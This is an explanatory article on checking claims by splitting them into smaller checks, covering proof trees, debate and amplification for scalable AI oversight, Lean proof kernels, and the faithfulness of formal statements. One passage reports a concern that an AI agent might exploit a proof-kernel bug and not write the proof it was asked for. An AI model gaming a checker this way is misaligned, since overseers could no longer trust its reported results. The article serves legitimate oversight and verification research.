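# Verifying claims by breaking them into smaller checks, in mathematics and in empirical fields

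## Breaking a claim into a tree of smaller checks

Verification by decomposition is a way to check a claim that is too large to check all at once, by splitting it into smaller claims, and splitting those again, until each is small enough to check directly. Mathematicians have long used this method to break theorems into lemmas, and auditors to break a year's accounts into single transactions. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have studied it as an answer to the problem of scalable oversight, which is how weaker overseers, usually people, can judge work they could not check unaided.

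How much confidence the method gives depends on how reliable the smallest checks are. A small program can check each inference in a mathematical proof with certainty, but an empirical claim breaks down into measurements and judgements, any of which may be wrong even when everyone involved has been careful.

### Two claims and their trees

Take the claims "this 60-page proof is correct" and "this drug lowers blood pressure". A tree for the proof might begin like this:

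- The theorem holds.
  - Lemma 1 holds.
    - Line 2 follows from line 1 by a stated rule.
    - Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2 by a stated rule, and so on.
  - Lemma 2 holds.
  - Lemmas 1 and 2 together imply the theorem.

The last entry is easy to forget. If nobody checks it, both lemmas can be true and the theorem false.

AI systems that write formal proofs build such trees as they work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes one such system for Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. When the system fails to prove a theorem directly, a reasoning model writes a proof sketch with named intermediate claims and leaves their proofs blank. The system then treats each claim as a separate theorem to prove.

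For the drug, with invented details, the tree might look like this:

- The drug lowers blood pressure in adults with hypertension.
  - Trial 1 was sound and found a drop.
    - Staff assigned patients to drug or placebo at random.
    - Nobody who took the readings knew which patient had which.
    - The average reading fell further in the drug group.
      - Patient 1 read 151 before treatment and 139 after, and so on for each patient.
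  - Trials 2 to 9, in the same way.

The claim at the top is the root. A leaf is a piece at the bottom that someone checks directly instead of splitting it further, such as one inference in the proof or one reading in the trial. Depth, written d, is the number of levels of splitting, so the drug tree has depth 3. Width, written q, is the number of subclaims at each split. Real trees are uneven, but if every split makes q subclaims, the tree has q^d leaves. For example, a tree with q = 10 and d = 4 has 10,000 leaves.

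A tree also needs an aggregation rule, which turns the answers to subclaims into an answer to the claim above them. The proof uses AND, which means every subclaim must hold. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a method for estimating whether an AI agent has done its task, also uses AND, requiring subclaims to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient. In its example, an agent has to fix a bug in a function, and the claim of success splits into "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". The split is logically exact, but the second subclaim takes more work to check because a new defect could be anywhere the change has effects.

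The top of the drug tree needs a different rule, because one failed trial doesn't show that the drug doesn't work. Real reviews weight trials by size and quality, but a majority vote is a reasonable first model. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use a similar claim, which holds if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. If 66 of 99 papers meet that condition, a critic must discredit 17 of them to remove the majority, but if only 50 do, discrediting one is enough. Under an AND rule, which requires every subclaim to hold, refuting one is always enough. Li and colleagues require any rule to give the right answer to a claim whenever it receives the right answers to the subclaims, and a human judge must be able to confirm this easily.

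### Twenty levels for a million steps

The number of leaves in a tree grows much faster than its depth. Suppose a program tests each of the 1,048,576 whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575 and reports that 82,025 of them are prime. Rerunning the program means repeating every test.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, use prime counting to show a shorter way to check a claim. Whoever makes the claim must also give the count for each half of the range, here 43,390 in the lower half and 38,635 in the upper. The two must add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too. The checker picks a wrong half, asks for the counts of its own two halves, and repeats the process. Since 1,048,576 is 2^20, twenty halvings leave a single number, and one primality test shows whether the count given for it is right. The whole tree has 1,048,576 leaves,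 but the checker follows a single branch with 20 nodes below the root. Doubling the range would add one node to that branch.

Halving also works when each step of a computation depends on the one before. Two parties who agree on the starting state but disagree on the final state compare their states at the midpoint. If they agree there, the error is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. *Specular* (2022) describes such a protocol by Canetti and colleagues, in which a client gives a computation to two untrusted servers and needs only one of them to be honest. TrueBit, the system in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), repeats the halving until it finds the first contested step, which its judges then check.

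Splitting a claim into more parts at each step makes the tree shallower but gives the checker more to read. *BitVMX* (2024), a design for running arbitrary programs on Bitcoin, needs 32 rounds to search 2^32 steps by halving, but only 8 if it splits them sixteen ways. With the sixteen-way split, the prover must publish 15 intermediate states per round instead of one, or about 120 in total instead of 32.

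Irving and colleagues point out that even an argument that seems linear can become a shallow tree. Someone states what the first half establishes, and the parties choose which half to discuss. After six halvings of a 60-page proof, less than a page is left to discuss.

Repeated halving finds an error only if someone knows which half is wrong at each step. A checker who chose halves at random would have a one in 1,048,576 chance of finding a single bad leaf among 1,048,576. The computation also has to be deterministic, as Irving and colleagues note for their protocol, because otherwise two honest parties can arrive at different midpoints.

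### Provers, verifiers and oracles

Complexity theorists describe checking as an exchange in which a strong, untrusted prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier decides whether to accept it. A good protocol has completeness, which means that the prover can get any true claim accepted, and soundness, which means that false claims fail except with a small stated probability. The soundness error is the greatest probability that a false claim passes.

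The main theorem of *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol in which the honest prover always convinces the verifier and the soundness error, the chance that a false claim passes, is at most 1/3. A verifier who runs such a protocol 26 times and rejects if any run fails will pass a false claim less than once in 2^40 (about a trillion) attempts.

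Those figures assume a verifier who never makes mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead models the verifier as a fallible person. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but each one also adds a chance of rejecting a true claim by mistake. If a reviewer gets each check right 99 times in 100, a true claim is guaranteed only about an 82% chance of passing 20 checks. Small checks may still work better than one big check, because people do easy tasks more reliably. In a worked example on matrix multiplication, five small randomised checks met the targets for both kinds of error, while direct multiplication with the same total effort did not. Zhang and colleagues assumed the mental load of each task in that example and did not measure it.

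An oracle is a source of answers, such as a database or a blood-pressure cuff, that one can query but not inspect. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses an oracle to represent human judgement and other outside feedback, such as search results and sensor readings.

### Existing, finding, trusting

When people say that a claim "can be broken down and checked", they may mean any of three things: a finite tree of smaller checks exists for the claim, someone can find that tree, or a weak verifier can trust the tree, once found, without reading all of it. Each of these can fail even when the ones before it hold.

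*Eureka* (2026) proves that a simple condition guarantees a finite tree in a system that splits up scientific tasks. The condition is that every claim has a rank, a whole number no smaller than zero, and each split makes finitely many subclaims, all with lower ranks than their parent. The splitting must then stop, because ranks cannot keep falling forever along a branch. A finished proof meets the condition easily. The drug claim has no obvious rank, because one can ask whether the cuff was accurate, then whether the instrument that calibrated it was accurate, and so on. Researchers stop at a reading because it is good enough, so the leaf remains somewhat uncertain. Even if every reading were exact, no finite list of them would logically imply the claim, because the trials cover only some patients and the claim covers all of them.

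Finding the tree can be most of the work. A bad split moves the whole difficulty into one part, as when a "lemma" restates the theorem in other words. *Maestro* (2026), a system in which AI agents develop formal proofs together, has one agent check each proposed set of lemmas for this fault before other agents try to prove them. Li and colleagues' theorem that an honest prover can win assumes that a suitable tree exists and, separately, that the prover can produce the children of any node and answer them within given time limits.

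Whether a reader can trust a claim without checking the whole tree depends on how much the conclusion relies on each leaf. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why no single-prover method can keep the verifier's work small for every computation that consults an oracle. If the output depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. The verifier can check fewer answers when the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change. Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on robust computations with up to 2^26 oracle calls, about 67 million, and the verifier needed a median of about 76 queries. Their protocol assumes that the verifier can reset the prover to an earlier state, which is possible with an AI model that the verifier runs.

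A knowledgeable opponent can substitute for robustness. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one party writes out every intermediate value of a computation and the other points to a single faulty step. For a circuit of 1,048,576 logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits to locate the disputed gate and three to check it. The method relies on the assumption that one of the two parties is honest and able to find the fault.

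### Why AI oversight took up the idea

Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, which works only while people can tell good output from bad. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. An expert could check the answer by reading all the records, but this would be very expensive and would produce only one training label. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and overseer widens. Their plan for Google DeepMind therefore uses AI to help with oversight, which they call "amplified oversight". UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the aim as reducing harder problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

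Three proposals from 2018 set the pattern for this approach. One of them, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), introduced iterated amplification for tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system. A person asked to compare two designs would ask several copies of an AI model subquestions, such as which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong. The person combines the answers, and the model is trained to give the combined answer directly. The improved model then answers the next round of subquestions, so each round of training can in effect reach one level further down the tree of subquestions. Nobody writes out the whole tree, and the finished model doesn't have to follow it.

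Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems. One was to apply a fixed shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times. The procedure splits this task in half, much as in the prime-counting example. The model learned each task from between 6,000 and 24,000 example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

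A month later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In plain reward modelling, people rate an AI agent's behaviour, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains to score well on the predictions. The recursive version uses each trained agent to help people rate the next one. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, a user would rely on previously trained agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the characters, because reading every draft in full would take too long. The ratings have to cover every aspect of the task, since the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody rates. Leike and colleagues also left open whether small mistakes by one generation of agents grow into larger mistakes in the next. They argue that if something prevents this growth,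 people can extend their trust from each generation to the next, as in a proof by induction.

Debate, the earliest of the three, has two AI systems argue over a claim in front of a weaker judge, so the judge needs to follow only one branch. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) groups it with iterated amplification and "factored cognition", a programme at the research group Ought in which people split hard tasks into parts that can each be done in a manageable time.

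Theorists who later analysed such schemes modelled a person as an oracle, a black box that can be queried but not inspected. One can ask a lawyer whether a clause is ambiguous, for example, but nobody can write out the procedure by which the lawyer decides. This matters because the most famous theorems about interactive proofs apply to computations with an exact mathematical description. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that these theorems become false once the computation can consult an oracle. A method that still works with an oracle is said to relativise, and Chen and colleagues treat this as a requirement for oversight.

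People also give different answers to the same question on different days, so *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, models each human answer as a draw from a probability distribution. Asking again averages out random error but doesn't correct mistakes that people make consistently. To avoid those, the procedure has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

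These considerations suggest that a finite tree is enough in mathematics, where the root is true if every leaf passes an exact check, whatever the tree's depth. In empirical fields, a finite tree yields only a finite list of fallible answers, so the root also needs a confidence bound, a limit computed from samples by a method that fails with at most a stated probability. One bad step invalidates a proof, but an empirical claim with more evidence than it needs can survive the loss of several leaves. Even a flawless formal proof may establish something other than what its author meant, and the leaves of an empirical case may all be wrong in the same direction, which resampling would not reveal.

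## Formal proofs and why a finite tree is enough

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in a precisely defined language, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. The last statement is the theorem. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's version, whose only rule is modus ponens, which derives B from A and "A implies B". Linking each statement to the ones it relies on turns the list into a tree, with the theorem at the root and axioms at the ends of the branches.

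Mathematicians almost never write formal proofs. They skip steps that a trained reader can fill in, so confidence in a published proof depends on readers checking it, which is hard when the proof is long. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, announced in 1979, ran to about 10,000 pages in scattered publications. Barendregt and Wiedijk report in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that some of the "well-known" results it relied on turned out to be invalid.

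### A short proof, line by line

Take the theorem "if A and B, then B and A". Barendregt and Wiedijk set out a system of rules that Gerhard Gentzen devised in 1934, and four of them are enough here:

- Assumption: anything follows from a set of assumptions that contains it.
- And-elimination: from "X and Y", derive X, or derive Y.
- And-introduction: from X and Y separately, derive "X and Y".
- Implies-introduction: if Y follows from the assumption X, derive "X implies Y" and drop the assumption.

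The proof has five lines:

| Line | Assumes | Statement | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A and B | A and B | assumption |
| 2 | A and B | B | and-elimination on line 1 |
| 3 | A and B | A | and-elimination on line 1 |
| 4 | A and B | B and A | and-introduction on lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | nothing | (A and B) implies (B and A) | implies-introduction on line 4 |

A proof kernel is the small program inside a proof assistant that checks each inference. At line 1 it finds the statement among the assumptions. At line 2 it looks up line 1, confirms that line 1 has the form "X and Y", and compares Y with line 2. At line 3 it does the same with X. At line 4 it confirms that the two halves of the new statement are lines 2 and 3, in that order. At line 5 it confirms that the left side of the implication is the dropped assumption and the right side is line 4.

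Every check compares symbols, regardless of what A and B mean. If line 3 had been C, the comparison would have failed and the kernel would have rejected the whole proof. The claim "this proof is correct" therefore splits into five leaves joined by AND. In Lean, a proof is one long expression instead of a list of lines, but the kernel also checks it part by part against fixed rules.

### Trusting the checker instead of the author

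A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs. Most proof assistants now aim to meet this criterion, which is named after N. G. de Bruijn, the mathematician who created the pioneering proof-checking system Automath. Barendregt and Wiedijk note that the checker stays small even though the proof may take up many megabytes.

*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) explains why a reader doesn't need to trust the author of a formal proof. The checker checks only the low-level proof, not the high-level script that produced it. A sceptic can write a new checker and then needs to trust only that program and the logic. It makes no difference whether the proof came from a careful mathematician, a search program or an AI model looking for shortcuts.

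The checker has to be small enough to inspect. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system for proving programs safe in which the parts one has to trust, including the logic and the definition of safety, total under 2,700 lines of code. By contrast, *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) repeats a remark by J Moore that the code of the prover NQTHM was for years longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a doubter would have done better to read the proofs.

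Storing every proof in full also takes a lot of memory. Robin Milner's alternative, the LCF architecture, keeps only the theorems, and the programming language guarantees that only the kernel's rules can create one. The drawback, as Paulson says, is that an outsider gets no certificate to check and has to trust that particular kernel.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that halving even numbers and replacing each odd n by 3n + 1 always leads to 1. The proof was invalid, but Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the official kernel lacked a check on one kind of data type, and that the old nanoda had an unrelated bug that happened to let the same proof through. Lean's developers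 pushed a fix an hour after the bug report.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as evidence against relying on second checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the first kernel missed, and he preferred a kernel that assumes very little, with features such as recursive data types derived outside it. Two days later, De Moura, Lean's creator, reported that a search with an OpenAI model had found more mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is a fair answer to Paulson's doubt that a second checker can help, although the errors came from a deliberate search, not from a proof someone had relied on. The two positions are also compatible, since a second checker is easier to write for a smaller kernel.

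### Infinitely many cases in a finite tree

Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so checking each case separately would require an infinite tree. One example is the claim that 0 + n = n for every whole number n. Addition is defined by two equations, n + 0 = n and n + S(m) = S(n + m), where S(m) is the number after m. Each case, such as 0 + 3 = 3, has a short proof from these equations, but proving them one by one would never end.

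Induction needs only two proofs:

- Base case: 0 + 0 = 0, by the first equation.
- Step: suppose 0 + n = n. Then 0 + S(n) = S(0 + n) by the second equation, and S(0 + n) = S(n) by the supposition.

The induction rule then gives the claim for every n. The rule is valid because every whole number is either 0 or can be reached from 0 by applying S repeatedly. The tree has two finite branches, and the second can be reused for each successive number. Anyone who doubts the case n = 1,000 can start from the base case and apply the second branch 1,000 times.

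Logicians have also studied the ω-rule, which takes the cases separately. It concludes "P(n) for every n" from proofs of P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on without end. The rule never leads from truths to a falsehood, but a node that uses it has infinitely many branches, so no kernel could finish checking them.

With the ω-rule, every true statement of arithmetic has a proof tree with roughly as many levels as the statement has logical symbols. A "for every" opens one branch per number, a "there exists" needs one branch with a suitable number filled in, and the equations at the bottom can be checked by calculation. For example, if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, the tree needs little more than one branch per even number, each ending in a sum such as 100 = 3 + 97.

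So finite depth is useful only with finite width. If every node has finitely many children and every path ends, the whole tree is finite, by König's lemma. This is why the rank condition for splitting scientific tasks, described earlier, required finitely many subclaims at each split.

### What has a finite proof

Anything provable has a finite tree by definition. In 1930 Kurt Gödel proved the stronger result that, in first-order logic, any statement that holds in every structure satisfying the axioms has a finite proof from those axioms. First-order logic is the system in which one can say "for every" and "there exists" about objects but not about sets of them.

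A statement can be true without having a proof in a given system. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, including induction. Its proofs are strings of symbols, so each can be given a number, and calculation can test whether a number n is the number of a proof of a given statement. In 1931 Gödel used this to construct a statement G that is true exactly when no number is the number of a proof of G. If G had a proof, a calculation within Peano arithmetic would confirm that the proof exists, so Peano arithmetic would prove both G and its negation. Therefore, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, G has no proof in it and is true.

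Adding G as an axiom only produces a new system with its own unprovable statement. The argument works for any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no such system can prove its own consistency.

For each n, Peano arithmetic can prove by calculation that n is not the number of a proof of G. Every case of G therefore has a finite proof, and the ω-rule would combine these proofs in one step. Peano arithmetic has no finite proof that covers all the cases together.

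### No computable limit on length

Even when a finite proof exists, nobody can calculate in advance how long it might have to be. If a program could compute, from the length of a statement, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, anyone could find out whether the statement is provable. They would list every string of symbols up to that limit, run the kernel on each, and conclude that no proof exists if none passed.

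This procedure would solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops. If a program stops, a proof can list the steps of its run. If it never stops, a system that proves only true statements of this kind has no proof that it stops. So deciding whether "this program stops" is provable would also decide whether it stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case, because one could write another program that runs the decider on that new program's own code and then does the opposite of what the decider predicts. Therefore no such computable limit can exist.

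This growth appears even in very small programs. Among Turing machines (simple model computers) with five states and two symbols, the longest run that starts from a blank tape and eventually halts takes 47,176,870 steps. A known six-state machine halts after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on, with fifteen 10s in all). Nobody could write out a proof that listed every step, so researchers proved that the machine halts by reasoning about patterns in its behaviour.

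Gödel noted in 1936 that stronger axioms can also shorten proofs enormously. Let N be a huge number with a short name, such as 10^(10^100), and consider the statement "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this statement with fewer than N symbols". If such a proof existed, Peano arithmetic could also refute the statement by examining the proof, and would be inconsistent. Assuming consistency, the statement is true and any proof of it has at least N symbols. A proof does exist, because it can rule out the finitely many shorter strings one by one.

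With "Peano arithmetic is consistent" as an added axiom, we can formalise the argument in the last paragraph instead, and the length of that proof barely depends on N. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski showed in 1971 that any new axiom that Peano arithmetic cannot prove shortens some proofs dramatically. For every computable function f, some theorem of Peano arithmetic has a proof of some length n with the new axiom, but no proof of length f(n) or less without it. Anyone who relies on the shorter proofs has to believe the new axiom.

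### What lemmas save

Lemmas shorten proofs without adding assumptions. Gentzen's cut rule lets us use a lemma L to prove a theorem: if we can prove L, and can prove the theorem assuming L, we can conclude the theorem. Gentzen showed that one can remove every cut from a proof in first-order logic, leaving a proof built only from pieces of the axioms and the theorem. The resulting proof can be far longer. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems that have short proofs with cuts, but whose proofs without cuts grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

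A small example shows where the growth comes from. Suppose 0 has some property I, x + 1 has it whenever x does, and the system has no induction rule for I. Without lemmas, a proof that 2^65,536 has property I has to apply the second assumption 2^65,536 times, a number with 19,729 digits.

Lemmas make this much shorter. Say that x has property J if adding 2^x to any number with property I gives another number with property I. Then 0 has J, because adding 2^0 means adding 1. If x has J, so does x + 1, because adding 2^(x+1) is the same as adding 2^x twice. So J satisfies the same two assumptions as I. Also, if m has J, then 2^m has I.

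We can define K from J in the same way, and L from K. We can then show in four single steps that 4 has L, so 2^4 = 16 has K, 2^16 = 65,536 has J, and 2^65,536 has I. Each further property adds another level to the tower and requires one more lemma and a longer definition.

A proof assistant stores each lemma once and refers back to it. Without lemmas, the same proof is still a finite tree, but it may be far too large for any computer to hold.

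### Why testing cases is no substitute

A general proof can be very hard to find, but checking a great many cases is not a safe substitute, as a famous example about prime numbers shows. The function π(x) counts the primes up to x. A standard estimate of π(x) is the logarithmic integral li(x), which is the integral of 1/ln t from 0 to x.

| x | π(x) | li(x), rounded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 168 | 178 |
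| 1,000,000 | 78,498 | 78,628 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 50,847,534 | 50,849,235 |

The estimate li(x) is too high in every row and at every other value anyone has computed. In 2018, Jan Büthe extended the result to all x from 2 to 10^19. But J. E. Littlewood had proved in 1914 that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely often. Carter Bays and Richard Hudson used the zeros of the Riemann zeta function to locate a region near 1.4 × 10^316 where this happens, since counting the primes directly would be hopeless.

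Spreading the tests more widely would hardly have helped. In 1994, Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak estimated, under two assumptions about those zeros, that the exceptions make up about 0.00000026 of all numbers on a logarithmic scale. Even someone who could draw numbers at random from that whole scale would need about four million draws, on average, to find one.

Littlewood's proof considers two cases, one where the Riemann hypothesis is true and one where it is false, and shows that the inequality π(x) < li(x) fails infinitely often in both cases. He could therefore prove the theorem without knowing whether the hypothesis is true. He could not have proved it by computing values of π(x), however many he computed.

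### Two proofs from late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, have real part 1/2. In November 2026, a very large check of cases and a general proof both appeared. The check was done in Lean and covered zeros with imaginary part up to 100 million. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the project's figures of 240 million lines of code (66 million without documentation and blank lines) and more than 240,000 hours of processor time on a supercomputer.

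A week later, on November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that covers every zero, in 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge works at Anthropic and produced the proof with its model Claude. He published no conventional paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. They had checked four conditions that Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had set out the week before:

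- The formal statement is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, though what a statement means is something no kernel can check.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file.
- The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with Mathlib's and found them identical.
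- The proof is valid. The official kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes a library of 175,187 modules whose low-level proof unpacks to 61.6 gigabytes. The proof depends on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. The checker Nanoda accepted the file in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and a newer checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. An older version of con-leche returned no verdict because it didn't support one data type that the proof uses. Finding the proof took months of expert-guided work with Claude.

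Con-leche exists because of kernel bugs like the one in July. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. He had not seen an agent do this unprompted. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a contradiction.

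De Moura (2026) describes the limits of that guarantee in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have a bug. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The translated checker, con-ron, also accepted the Riemann proof, and the two compilers are very unlikely to share the same bug.

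A machine-checked proof of a famous result can also be short. On December 2 Anthropic released a counterexample, found by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry, including lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. In the formulation given in Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem*, the task was to show that every bounded linear operator on a separable Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. The counterexample is an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. Although it is a single operator, proving this means ruling out infinitely many candidate subspaces.

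The Lean code has 3,753 lines in 16 files and builds on Mathlib. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt it from source on a separate machine. Lean's official checker and two others, nanoda and lean4lean, all accepted the proof, which uses the same three axioms as the Riemann proof. The auditors also tried to make the checks fail. Lean rejected the proof when they deleted the word "closed" from the statement, which makes the statement false, and nanoda rejected it when they removed one of the three axioms from the permitted list. The Lean proof contradicts two 2023 preprints, by Per Enflo and Charles Neville, that claimed to prove every such operator has an invariant subspace.

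## What a machine-checked proof leaves open

A proof kernel can establish that a formal statement follows from the axioms. It cannot establish that the statement means what its author says it means, or that the result is worth having. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, divide verification into three layers:

- Valid derivation: each step follows by the rules. A machine can check this.
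- Faithful statement: the formal statement, with every definition it uses, means the same as the informal question. Someone who knows the subject has to judge this.
- Significance: the result is new and matters. A research community works this out over time.

People who check a proof line by line also check the statement being proved, because following the argument requires understanding what it is about. With machine checking, no one has to read the proof, so someone has to check the statement separately.

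For some theorems, a reader can check in a minute that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof that Claude wrote in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, but the statement fits on one line and involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. The statement of Carleson's theorem, a hard result about Fourier series, takes more work to check. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) collects the main statements and their definitions in a single file of 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the project.

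### A definition that makes a theorem trivial

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose (this example is invented) that a formal version uses these definitions:

- d divides n if d = n × k for some whole number k.
- p is prime if p is greater than 1 and no number strictly between 1 and p divides p.

The second definition is correct, but the first has d and n swapped. As written, a number divides p only if it is a multiple of p, and no number between 1 and p is a multiple of p. Every number above 1 therefore counts as prime, and the conjecture has a one-line proof: n = 2 + (n − 2).

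A kernel would accept this proof, and the theorem would read exactly like Goldbach's conjecture. Anyone who tried to prove that 9 is not prime would discover the mistake in the definition of a prime. Using Mathlib's definition would avoid it, because so many other proofs depend on that definition that someone would have noticed an error.

AI translators make similar mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a test in which researchers asked one such program to formalise the false inference that if 3^x is 5, then 3^(x+2) is 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5, or 45). The program declared x to be a natural number. No natural number x makes 3^x equal to 5, so the assumption can never hold, and the false inference became provable. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an AI agent translated graduate-level statements into Lean; 89.5% of the translations compiled, but only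 60.5% were faithful to the originals.

Kallel and El Louadi list six kinds of mismatch:

| Kind of mismatch | How it arises |
| --- | --- |
| Quantifiers in the wrong order | "One constant works for every packing" becomes "every packing has a constant that works" |
| Substitute target | A more convenient statement replaces the original, and only an informal argument connects them |
| Purpose-made definition | The file defines a standard notion afresh, as with "divides" above |
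| Narrower range | The theorem covers fewer objects than the claim |
| Hypothesis met only formally | The object satisfies the formal condition, but may not be the object people had in mind |
| Purpose-made encoding | A theorem about computation uses its own model of a computer |

The quantifier example comes from Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. Despite years of careful work on the project, a reader found that an error term in the underlying text could depend on the packing.

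Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can settle whether a formal statement is faithful to the informal question. A mechanical comparison needs both in formal language, so someone must first formalise the question, and that translation may be unfaithful too. The regress stops only when someone judges that a formal statement means what they had in mind. An AI model can also make this judgement, but that does not make it a proof. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which sets out an audit procedure for AI-produced results, treats translation back into ordinary language as only a hint of faithfulness, since the back-translation may also be unfaithful.

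### OpenAI's 218 definitions

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science, most on problems that had been open for decades. Each came with a Lean proof that had no unproved steps and used only Lean's three standard axioms.

Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements that people need to audit take up 55.6 KB, about a quarter of one percent of the material. But the statement files introduce 218 definitions of their own to support 38 theorems, and an auditor has to compare each definition with the standard one. One file, on a lattice problem that matters for cryptography, has 40 of these definitions, including its own versions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. The project's metadata lists the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI agent did the review, although Kallel and El Louadi concede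 that people may have read the statements without recording it.

One of the ten results refutes Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that, for certain infinite groups, an algebra of operators built from the group determines the group. OpenAI's model constructed infinitely many different groups with the same algebra. Within a day, a critique appeared arguing that the groups lacked a property the conjecture requires, namely that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. The critique also seemed to be machine-written, and the institution it came from apparently existed only as a website. After four weeks, Kallel and El Louadi could find no specialist who had publicly said what the 223-line formal statement means.

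By contrast, in May an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture of Erdős on distances between points, and on the same day five mathematicians published a simplified version of its argument that they had checked themselves.

The Connes dispute is a weaker example of unfaithful formalisation than Kallel and El Louadi suggest. By their own account, the formal statement includes the conjugacy condition and defines it in the standard way. The kernel therefore checked that the constructed groups satisfy it. Someone who still denies this has to find a fault in the kernel or the definitions, and objecting to the lemmas in the written paper isn't enough.

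Kallel and El Louadi also ask whether the file defines another required property, Kazhdan's property (T), too narrowly. Lean sorts its objects into size levels, and the definition considers only Hilbert spaces on the same level as the group. This restriction is harmless, because if the property fails on a larger space, it also fails on a subspace small enough for the definition to cover. Someone could prove that in Lean, so a kernel can do part of the audit. More generally, if a definition written for one project is proved equivalent to a well-tested one, people don't need to review it further.

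Proving whole theorems equivalent is less informative, because any two proved theorems are logically equivalent. It can still expose inconsistent reviewing. *Beyond Compilation* used Lean to prove four rejected translations equivalent to ones that human reviewers had accepted for the same statement.

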